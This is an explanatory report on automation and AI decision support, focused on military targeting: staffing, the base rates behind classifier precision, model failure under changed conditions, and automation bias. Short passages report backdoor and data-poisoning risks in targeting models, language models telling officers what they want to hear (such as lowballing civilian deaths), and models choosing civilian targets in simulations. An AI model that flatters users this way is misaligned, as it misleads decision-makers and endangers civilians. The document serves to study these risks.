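| Human errors fall | People and machines both still fail, and coordination between them can break down | A nurse no longer misjudges the speed of a drip, but can type an extra zero into the pump |

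The third row includes what human-factors researchers call automation surprises, when a machine does something its operators didn't expect. The machine may be working as designed. For example, a driver may think the car is steering, not realizing that a firm tug on the wheel a minute ago switched the steering assistance off. The more modes and features a machine has, the more ways its operators can lose track of what it is doing.

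The first row refers to Woods and Erik Hollnagel's law of stretched systems. It holds that every system operates at the limit of its capacity, so people will use any improvement "to achieve a new intensity and tempo of activity". A hospital that buys a scanner twice as fast may book twice as many patients, leaving the radiographers as busy as before. An Atlantic Council commentary similarly predicts that the armed forces will never save on staff, because they will always push their systems further.

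Stretching isn't necessarily a failure, since the hospital's patients get their scans sooner and its managers may have wanted that. But the hospital hasn't saved any staff, and it no longer has much spare capacity for when the scanner breaks.

The table, which the paper takes from a 1997 handbook chapter, is a good catalogue of what can go wrong. But it contains no numbers, so a buyer can't use it to judge how often these problems arise or how large the benefits are. The row on errors could also be true even if the total number of errors fell sharply. Some nurses will type an extra zero, but the pump may prevent many more mistakes than that.

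### More automation, before and after a failure

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey quantified both the benefits and the drawbacks of automation in their 2014 meta-analysis, which gave the lumberjack effect its statistical support. They found 18 experiments published since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted a design as more automated if the machine did more within one stage of the job or also took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only supplying information.

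Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the authors ranked the designs within each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means there was no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
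| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation tended to improve routine work and reduce workload, but operators knew less about what was going on and coped worse after a breakdown. The gain in routine performance is the best supported of these results, and the other three are much less certain. The tests were one-tailed, which makes it easier to reach statistical significance, yet the result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold and the one for situation awareness only just met it. Results for workload also varied between experiments, and in two of them it rose sharply with automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers'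 workload in partly automated cars as mixed too.

The authors also looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated design had moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In these experiments, the gain in routine performance was larger (+0.68) and the loss after a failure was much larger (−0.90), although only two of the six seem to have measured that loss. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever taking over by hand matters. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance (2014)* gives similar advice, based on an experiment with simulated weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left the release to them than when it did everything. However, they made the largest tracking errors when they had no automation.

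A newer experiment reproduced part of the pattern. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students keep aircraft from coming too close to each other in an air traffic control simulation. For half the students, the software only highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and for the other half, it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but they didn't resolve significantly fewer of them. They also trusted their software more, even though it caught no more conflicts. This may be because the simpler version also highlighted many harmless pairs.

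Researchers still dispute whether trained professionals show the same effect. The main evidence that they don't is a nuclear simulator experiment that Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, a group that includes three of the four people who wrote the 2014 meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They argue that the experiment didn't test how operators cope when automation fails, because the fault was in a valve in the simulated plant and the software guiding operators through their procedures kept working.

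They also object that the measure of awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what the readings were. They add that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

Wickens and colleagues are defending their own work, but the objection about the valve is serious. They also concede that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in realistic settings and call the question open. An army can't yet assume that its trained crews would escape the effect, or that they would suffer it as badly as students do.

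### Where automation does save staff and prevent errors

Automation can reduce the number of staff without reducing the training they need, as happened in proofreading. Proofreaders used to compare a manuscript with the typeset pages and mark the typesetter's mistakes, but digital proofs made that task unnecessary. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), employment in the occupation fell, and the remaining proofreaders now do work closer to copy-editing, which takes more expertise and pays better.

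Waymo's cars have had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is the best evidence against Hoffman and colleagues' claim that "automation reduces errors" is a myth. Their warning that automated systems bring new and unanticipated problems is better supported. A person who drives into closed roadworks makes one mistake, but a flaw in a car's software affects every car that runs it. Three Waymo cars entered the same freeway closure on the same day.

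Bainbridge noted that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that people who had collected figures on these errors were reluctant to publish them. Responsibility for an accident can be hard to divide between the people who built a machine and those who ran it. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributed the 2003 Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

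Automation that handles almost everything may even be safer than automation that hands back control at short notice. The Waymo passenger has nothing to take over. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes research at Macquarie University in which drivers who used automation but had to be ready to respond overestimated their readiness and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually. This fits Bainbridge's argument that the response must be automatic when a failure leaves only seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

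### Maven: 20 people in place of 2,000

The most striking military evidence against the staffing myth comes from the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that US forces use to find and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. The software combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets, and analysts check the labels. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could carry out a strike, and a user can choose one, order the strike and review the damage without leaving the program.

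Much of this automation replaces clerical work. Staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which directed strikes against targets that might soon move or disappear. The corps used roughly 20 people, whereas the earlier cell had the benefit of more than 2,000. However, the corps achieved this in exercises against practice targets, without an enemy trying to deceive or jam it. Probasco interviewed soldiers and contractors and watched one of the exercises.

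The figure of 2,000 may also include far more than one targeting cell. The entire air operations centre for the Iraq war had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003. The U.S. Air Force's *CFACC provides guidance for coalition air campaign* calls that centre the "central nervous system" of all air and space operations in the war. According to Air Force Magazine (2003), the coalition carried out about 20,000 strikes but attacked only 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 other "dynamic" ones. If the 2,000 were the centre's staff, most of them probably worked on the rest of the air war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes them as support staff, which also suggests that the figure covers more than a targeting cell. A hundredfold saving is therefore probably exaggerated, but even a fivefold one would be remarkable.

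Some of the work has moved to people who aren't counted among the 20 in the cell, including the software's developers and the technicians who keep the data flowing. At least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70, helped to develop Maven, and they worked with the corps in 90-day cycles of building, testing and revising. When a change in the weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. But many cells can share the same software, so the development work per cell could be small. CSIS estimates that Maven now has roughly 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

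Maven is therefore good evidence that software can greatly reduce the staff needed for a given amount of targeting. But the armed forces may not employ fewer people, because their plans suggest that they would rather strike more targets, as the law of stretched systems predicts. Probasco reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. At that rate, a cell of 20 people could give each decision little more than a minute of one person's time.

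In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including, according to media reports, a school. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day (Al-Monitor, 2026). CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) puts it at nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If that is right, US forces could already strike more than 500 targets in a day without Maven, and the tenfold figure can't describe the number of strikes. That number also depends on the aircraft and missiles available and on how many targets planners chose before the war, so nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how much of the increase came from software.

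A higher tempo can also increase the total number of errors, even when the error rate falls. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day and 4 percent of the strikes are mistakes, or four a day. If new software halves the error rate but the force now strikes 1,000 targets a day, it makes 20 mistakes a day.

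## How reliable is a machine's judgement about whom to attack?

In the example of the faster strike force, 4 percent was the share of strikes that hit the wrong target. Developers usually report a different figure, the share of test cases that their software labels correctly. That figure can be 90 percent even if most of the people the software picks out are civilians.

### What "90 percent accurate" leaves out

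Suppose an army has software that goes through records on every adult in a territory, such as phone data, and flags the people it classes as fighters. Four quantities describe how well it works:

- The base rate is the share of the adults who really are fighters.
- Sensitivity is the share of the fighters that the software flags.
- Specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone.
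- Precision is the share of the flagged people who really are fighters.

Suppose 20,000 of 1,000,000 adults are fighters, a base rate of 2 percent. With a sensitivity of 90 percent, the software flags 18,000 fighters and misses 2,000. With a specificity of 90 percent, it also flags a tenth of the other 980,000 people, or 98,000. So only about 16 percent of the 116,000 people it flags are fighters.

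The software is still "90 percent accurate", because it is right about 900,000 of the million adults. A program that never flagged anybody would be 98 percent accurate.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any such numbers. If s is the sensitivity, q is the false-positive rate (100 percent minus the specificity) and π is the base rate, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

In the example, that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or about 0.16.

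For a given base rate, precision depends only on the ratio s/q, which is how many times more likely the software is to flag a fighter than to flag someone else. Here the ratio is 9. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on software that predicts violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1 percent the ratio must reach 99 for half the flags to be right. It estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. A tool with that ratio would have a precision of about 8 percent in the invented territory. Predicting crime differs from identifying fighters, but both involve inferring something about a person that no camera can see.

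The table varies the example.

| Adults | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 90% | 18,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 99% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 90% | 99.8% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 50% | 90% | 90% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

When fighters are rare, specificity (the share of non-fighters correctly cleared) matters far more than sensitivity (the share of fighters found). If about 2 percent of the people assessed were fighters, software that found every fighter but wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else would have a precision (the share of flagged people who are fighters) of only 17 percent. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, give a figure of roughly 90 percent for Israel's AI-recommended targets in Gaza.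 That figure is precision rather than specificity, so it means that about one target in ten was wrong.

In the last row, the army uses the software only where fighters are common, such as along a front line where they make up half the adults. The software is no better than in the first row, but its precision is 90 percent. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about a detector of AI-written essays, whose precision rises from about 16 to 95 percent when only the base rate changes.

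A commander therefore has a good reason to restrict such software to places where a large share of the people are fighters. But the base rate is usually a guess, and civilians who stay near a front line may share houses, roads and phone masts with fighters, which makes them harder to tell apart. If the specificity there were 70 percent, the precision would fall to 75 percent. If an army tries the software at the front and then runs it across a whole city, the precision falls from the figure in the last row of the table to the figure in the first, even though the software is the same.

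Checking the flagged people again helps if the second check makes different mistakes. If a second method had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first but its errors were unrelated, it would leave 16,200 fighters and 9,800 others on the list, a precision of 62 percent. A second method that relied on the same phone records would probably repeat many of the original errors.

### Why a good test score may not survive combat

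The example assumes that the army knows the software's sensitivity and specificity. In practice, developers estimate them from test cases, and the estimates may be badly wrong when the software operates outside its competence envelope.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how much a neural network relies on the vehicle itself when it identifies military vehicles in radar images. On a long-used set of images of ten vehicles, a modern network is right 99.1 percent of the time. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle is, and trained the network on the thin frame of ground that remained. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The training and test images show similar ground around each vehicle, so a network can do well by learning the ground.

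Shaya then used a newer set of pictures, showing 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. A network trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8 percent on other pictures from those two scenes, but 22.8 percent on pictures from a factory, a city and woodland. Hiding the background raised the score in the new places to 30.8 percent. Most of the drop remained, so what the network had learned about the old surroundings explains only part of it.

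The angle from which the radar looks down also matters. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also trained the network on pictures of most vehicle types at the test angle but left out a few types. At a 45-degree gap, it recognised the missing types 9.0 percent of the time, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no pictures of any type at that angle, because it mostly labelled them as types it knew. Similarly, military software that had seen all the enemy's tanks from above could mistake an unfamiliar fuel lorry for one of them.

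Telling 40 kinds of cars and lorries apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so these percentages are not estimates of a weapon's error rates. But tests on military footage are also a reason for caution. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tried publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO and several defence firms among others, had never released the footage, so no detector could have learned from it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without separating military vehicles from civilian ones.

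The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Strict marking explains some of the low scores, since software that found a tank could lose credit if the box it drew left out the gun barrel. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved results from the air but worsened them from the ground. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need to train on military data. According to Küsters and Conradie, Ukraine already trains targeting models on data from its own battlefields. The study is strong evidence against relying on a civilian detector in war, but weak evidence about systems trained on battlefield data.

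As with Waymo's crash figures, an average can also hide the conditions in which software fails. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a general-purpose image model to classify military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81 percent of the time in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third. They had only 289 images and were not trying to build the best possible classifier, but a buyer who had seen only the first two videos would have expected accuracy above 80 percent.

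Nobody caused those failures on purpose, but in war an enemy will try to cause them. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists electronic jamming and deliberately misleading inputs among the problems radar recognition must withstand. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that an enemy could corrupt the training data or plant a hidden trigger, so that a model behaves normally in tests and misidentifies targets later. Their evidence for such failures comes from experiments, and they consider the same failures plausible in military systems.

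Simpler deception may be enough. If fighters learn that the software flags convoys, they can travel in single cars among civilian traffic, which lowers the software's sensitivity. If the developers respond by making it flag single cars, its specificity falls instead.

Records also go out of date. A fighter gives his phone to his brother, or a militia moves out of a building and a clinic moves in. Software working from the old data may then identify the brother or the clinic as a target, and assign that result a high confidence score.

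A deeper problem is that the labels in the data are often only analysts' opinions. To measure sensitivity and specificity, developers have to know which people in the test really were fighters. When they rely on opinions instead, a high score means that the software agrees with the analysts, who may be wrong. A strike seldom shows whether they were right, because the army may have no way to identify the dead. If it records them as fighters anyway, its mistakes are used to train the next version.

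Finally, as with Waymo's cars, a flaw in the software affects every copy. Ten analysts tend to make different mistakes, and one may notice another's. But if a program has learned that people who often change phones are fighters, and aid workers often change phones, it will flag aid workers as fighters in every district where the army uses it. Developers can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do with analysts, but first somebody has to notice the pattern.

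### False reports in good prose

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can sort intelligence reports and suggest targets in ordinary sentences. Their errors are harder to see because, as Küsters and Conradie point out, the models give wrong answers in the same fluent, confident prose as right ones, whereas a blurred radar picture looks doubtful. Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe a practical example of this danger, a false report about a Chinese ship, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

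The errors may also be biased. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that models sometimes tell users what they want to hear. An officer plainly eager to strike might get too low an estimate of civilian deaths. Random errors would partly cancel out over many strikes, but errors that favour attacking would add up.

### Recognising a tank and judging an attack

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians and to spare people who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Complying takes more than recognising people and objects, because the law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

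Whether an object is a tank is a recognition question, with a right answer that somebody can often check. Recognition becomes harder when lawful and unlawful targets look almost the same. In one experiment in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small commercial AI models defended against enemy drones in a simulation that also contained birds and civilian drones. Across 240 games, the models attacked at most one bird. But each model attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more, because they have much the same shape as enemy drones and differ in details such as colour and markings. Stronger models might read the markings better, but that would help little against an enemy whose drones have none.

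To judge whether someone is surrendering, a machine has to recognise visible signs such as raised hands or a white flag, but it also has to interpret what the person intends. A man with his arms up may be surrendering or signalling to his unit, and a badly wounded man may be unable to raise his arms. Surrenders are also rare, so developers have few examples to train a system on, and a system that misses even a small share of them will kill people who have given up.

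Judging whether an attack's expected harm to civilians is excessive requires weighing that harm against the military advantage, and recognising objects is only a small part of this. Suppose a tank is parked beside a block of flats. Software might identify the tank and estimate that 30 people are in the building, but the military advantage of destroying the tank depends on what it is about to do and what the attacking force is planning. Destroying it matters much more if it covers the only bridge the force can cross that night than if it has broken down, yet it could look the same in a photograph either way. Even people who agree on all the facts may disagree about how many civilian deaths the bridge would justify. Software can help with the estimates, including the likely blast damage, but there is no agreed answer against which to score its judgement of whether the harm is excessive.

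Researchers who test legal judgement therefore have to supply their own standard. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and asked them what to do in each. Three experts in military law had turned the legal principles into checklists, and three language models marked the answers against those checklists. These three were also among the nine models being tested, which is a weakness in the design.

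The share of recommendations that complied with the law ranged from 31 percent, for a small model that can run on a laptop, to 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total, followed by attacks on protected sites at 27 percent. Models that failed to mention a legal constraint tended to break it, so many of the violations seem to have occurred because the model did not identify the constraint. When Li and colleagues compressed the weakest model to run faster on limited hardware, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 percent. That matters for weapons, which may have to rely on onboard computers without a connection to a data centre.

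The top score dates from early 2026, and today's best models would probably score higher. But the models in WARBENCH had an easier job than a commander, because they received the facts in writing. In the field, any mistake in recognising the tank or counting the people in the flats would add to the mistakes in legal judgement.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let three older models choose targets over many turns in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets at some point. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on, an increase that a test of a single decision would miss. Their average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

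### The case for machine judgement

People do not necessarily judge better than machines. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions about patients, students and prisoners made by experts and by simple statistical formulas, and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000. Depending on the analysis, statistical methods were clearly more accurate in a third to almost half of the studies, and experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

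A formula has the advantage of giving the same fact the same weight every time, whereas tiredness or a vivid detail may sway an expert. This consistency should have some value in war, where the person deciding may also be frightened or angry.

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts, correctly most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay home. Facts like that are rare in most of the settings that Grove and colleagues reviewed, which is partly why the formulas did well. Such facts may be more common in war, where a fighter can desert or surrender and an enemy may deliberately create situations that the formula doesn't cover.

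In medicine, a large randomised trial compared AI-supported breast screening with the standard reading by two radiologists in nearly 106,000 Swedish women (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each X-ray and helped them find suspicious areas. Radiologists detected 80.5 percent of the cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the gain in sensitivity didn't require more false alarms. The trial's interim results also showed a 44.3 percent cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

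The base rate matters here as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the same interim results, which cover about 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and called back 2.2 percent of those screened. Precision was 28.3 percent with AI and 24.8 percent without it, so even with AI about seven in ten of the women called back did not have cancer. This is a good result for screening, where a false alarm leads to worry and another examination. Software with the trial's sensitivity and specificity would flag 16,100 fighters in the invented territory, along with 14,700 other people.

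Screening differs from targeting in other ways too.

| | Breast screening in the Swedish trial | Choosing whom to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out who was right | Further tests and two years of follow-up reveal most cancers | Often nobody establishes who the dead were |
| Conditions | X-rays of the same part of the body, taken in a similar way | Sensors, terrain, weather and viewing angles vary |
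| Opposition | Tumours don't adapt to the software | The enemy hides and creates false signs |
| A false alarm | Leads to another examination | Can kill the wrong person |
| The question | Is there cancer? | Is this a lawful target, and is the expected harm acceptable? |

The trial is good evidence that software can improve experts' judgement when the task is stable and somebody checks the results. It doesn't show how well AI would do without radiologists, and it is little evidence of how well AI would do against an enemy who tries to defeat it.

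A fair test would compare targeting software with human analysts working from the same data under the same pressure, and the analysts might do worse. Küsters and Conradie accept that AI could in theory reduce civilian casualties by being more precise, but they find no evidence that it has.

How well the medical evidence applies also depends on the target. Software that looks for tanks in satellite pictures can be tested under conditions fairly close to those of the trial, since an army can park tanks in many places, photograph them in different weather and know exactly which pictures show them. An army can't check a list of suspected fighters this way, because it has no independent way to find out who most of the people on it really are.

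## Why do people trust machines more than the machines deserve?

An army may never learn which of its software's recommendations were wrong. But people also follow wrong advice when the evidence against it is on the same screen, even in laboratories where nobody is deceiving them. They do this partly because checking takes time and most machines are usually right, so sensible people leave many of the machines' answers unchecked. This makes overtrust hard to distinguish from reasonable reliance, especially after something has gone wrong.

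### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways of dealing with automation. Use means choosing to switch a machine on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting a machine that would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without regard for its effect on the people who work with the machine. If a hospital buys a patient monitor and then halves the night shift, that may be abuse. The remaining nurses may have no time to check the monitor (misuse), or they may silence it because it beeps all night (disuse).

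Parasuraman and Riley blame disuse largely on false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore the base rate. People stop responding to an alarm that is usually false.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains misuse and disuse partly by calibration, which is how well trust matches a machine's capability. It refines this idea with resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when a machine's capability changes. Someone who trusts an excellent satnav only slightly more than a terrible one has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions and moments, as when a driver trusts a car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway but not in snow. A driver without specificity could have the right amount of trust on average and still overtrust the car whenever it snows.

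People have trusted machines both too much and too little outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

### A fallible aid on a simulated flight

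Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which needed constant attention. They also had to respond to 100 events by pressing the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

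Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other students had only the gauges and the map. The table gives the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

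| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors), and almost a quarter obeyed all six.

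Even so, the aid improved the overall score. It added about 11 correct responses where it worked and removed about six where it failed. If each mistake it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each mistake it prevented, the students would have been better off without it. That could easily be true in a real cockpit, where automation tends to fail in unusual conditions.

The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. They still relied on it too heavily, so an inflated opinion of the machine can't be the whole explanation.

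### Why people stop checking

One cause is the wish to save effort. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that systems that reduce mental work also encourage people to hand over judgement they ought to keep. Buyers want less mental work, and it is hard to get that without handing over some of this judgement too. An accountant who buys software to add up expenses has no reason to add them up again, but may also stop asking whether a £900 taxi fare is plausible.

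Other tasks also draw attention away. In Skitka's experiment, the joystick needed constant movement while the gauges were normal nearly all the time, so the gauges were easy to neglect. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated attention as the link between automation complacency, studied mostly in people who monitor a machine, and automation bias, studied mostly in people who take its advice. In both cases, people pay too little attention to the information that would reveal the machine's error. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for attention, and that experts as well as beginners are prone to both problems. Inattention may not explain every case, because a person can also look at the right gauge and still believe the computer instead.

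People may also believe the machine's analysis is better than their own, which it often is. In Skitka's experiment, the students who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to make more errors of both kinds. A general inclination to trust machines seems to matter less. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency caught 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

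Sharing responsibility can make people less careful, an effect psychologists call social loafing in human groups. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. People may treat a machine as another member of the group. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, but they answered the questionnaire after the flights and may have been explaining their own behaviour. In a follow-up with 144 students, adding a human co-pilot didn't reduce errors of either kind. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they may have been distracted as well as relying on their partners.

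Finally, checking a machine's work takes time, and the person who would have to do it is often not the person a mistake would harm. A call-centre worker paid a fixed amount per case loses money by double-checking the software, while the customer suffers if the software is wrong. A manager who sets pay this way can cause misuse even if everyone involved has an accurate opinion of the machine.

### Following a faulty robot through smoke

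In a 2016 Georgia Tech study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after seeing it perform badly. Each volunteer followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room. In some cases, it first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. While the volunteer sat reading with the door shut, the experimenters filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was brightly lit and pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The way they had come in was in another direction and had exit signs.

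All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had watched it perform badly a few minutes before. The researchers tried out different failures on the other 16 of the study's 42 volunteers. For several, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Even then, some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

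The researchers suggested that the robot had become an "authority figure" under time pressure. Alan Wagner, a member of the team, said that people seem to think such robots "know more about the world than they really do". Wagner later wrote in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that people in emergencies are tense, confused and likely to react to a robot without considering its performance. If so, the volunteers might have had no particular belief about the robot's abilities.

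The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several less alarming explanations that the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Following it was also more reasonable than it sounds, because the corridor they had come through was full of smoke, and a robot that has trouble finding a meeting room might still be able to find an exit.

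The result also depends on the setting. In the Georgia Tech group's simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people stopped trusting a robot that had made mistakes. Wagner mentions another team's staged evacuation in which only about 12 percent of the evacuees followed a robot. The 2016 experiment is good evidence that a recent failure doesn't always put people off, but it doesn't show that everyone would follow a robot in other buildings.

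### The reliability paradox

The more often a machine is right, the less reason its users have to check it. They then catch a smaller share of its errors, because they look less often, expect to find nothing and get little practice at recognising mistakes. This is called the reliability paradox, and it differs from the lumberjack effect, which concerns how much of a job the machine does rather than how often it is right.

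A more reliable machine can therefore lead to more uncorrected errors, but only up to a point. The table compares three hypothetical machines that each make 10,000 decisions.

| Machine's errors | Share that people catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| 200 | 60% | 80 |
| 20 | 10% | 18 |

The second machine makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but switching to it makes the results worse. Switching from the second to the third makes them much better, even though people now miss nine errors out of ten, because the third machine makes only 20 errors and users can't miss more than that. A buyer therefore has to know both how often the machine fails and how often its users notice.

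Some evidence supports the paradox. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly very high than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn and colleagues infer that greater accuracy makes automation bias more likely. That may be right, but the aids differed in consistency as well as average accuracy. Seeing an aid perform badly reminds users that it can fail, so the inconsistency could explain some or all of the difference.

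### When is a check worth making?

A simple rule is to check a machine's answer when

chance of error × chance of catching it × harm > cost of checking

Suppose a bookkeeper uses software that reads invoices. A check costs $1 of her time and catches 80 percent of errors.

| Type of invoice | Chance of error | Harm from an error | Expected benefit of a check | Worth $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | $200 | $0.32 | No |
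| New format | 5% | $200 | $8 | Yes |
| Very large | 0.2% | $20,000 | $32 | Yes |

A rational bookkeeper skips the ordinary invoices and checks the other two types, while a complacent one skips all three. Over 1,000 ordinary invoices, both let through about two errors, which cost $400. Checking every invoice would have cost $1,000 and prevented only $320 of harm, so neither was wrong to skip them. An auditor who saw only these invoices couldn't tell which bookkeeper was complacent.

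Then 100 invoices arrive in the new format, and the software gets about five of them wrong. The rational bookkeeper spends $100 on checks, catches four of the errors and loses $200 on the fifth, for a total of $300. The complacent one catches none of them and loses $1,000.

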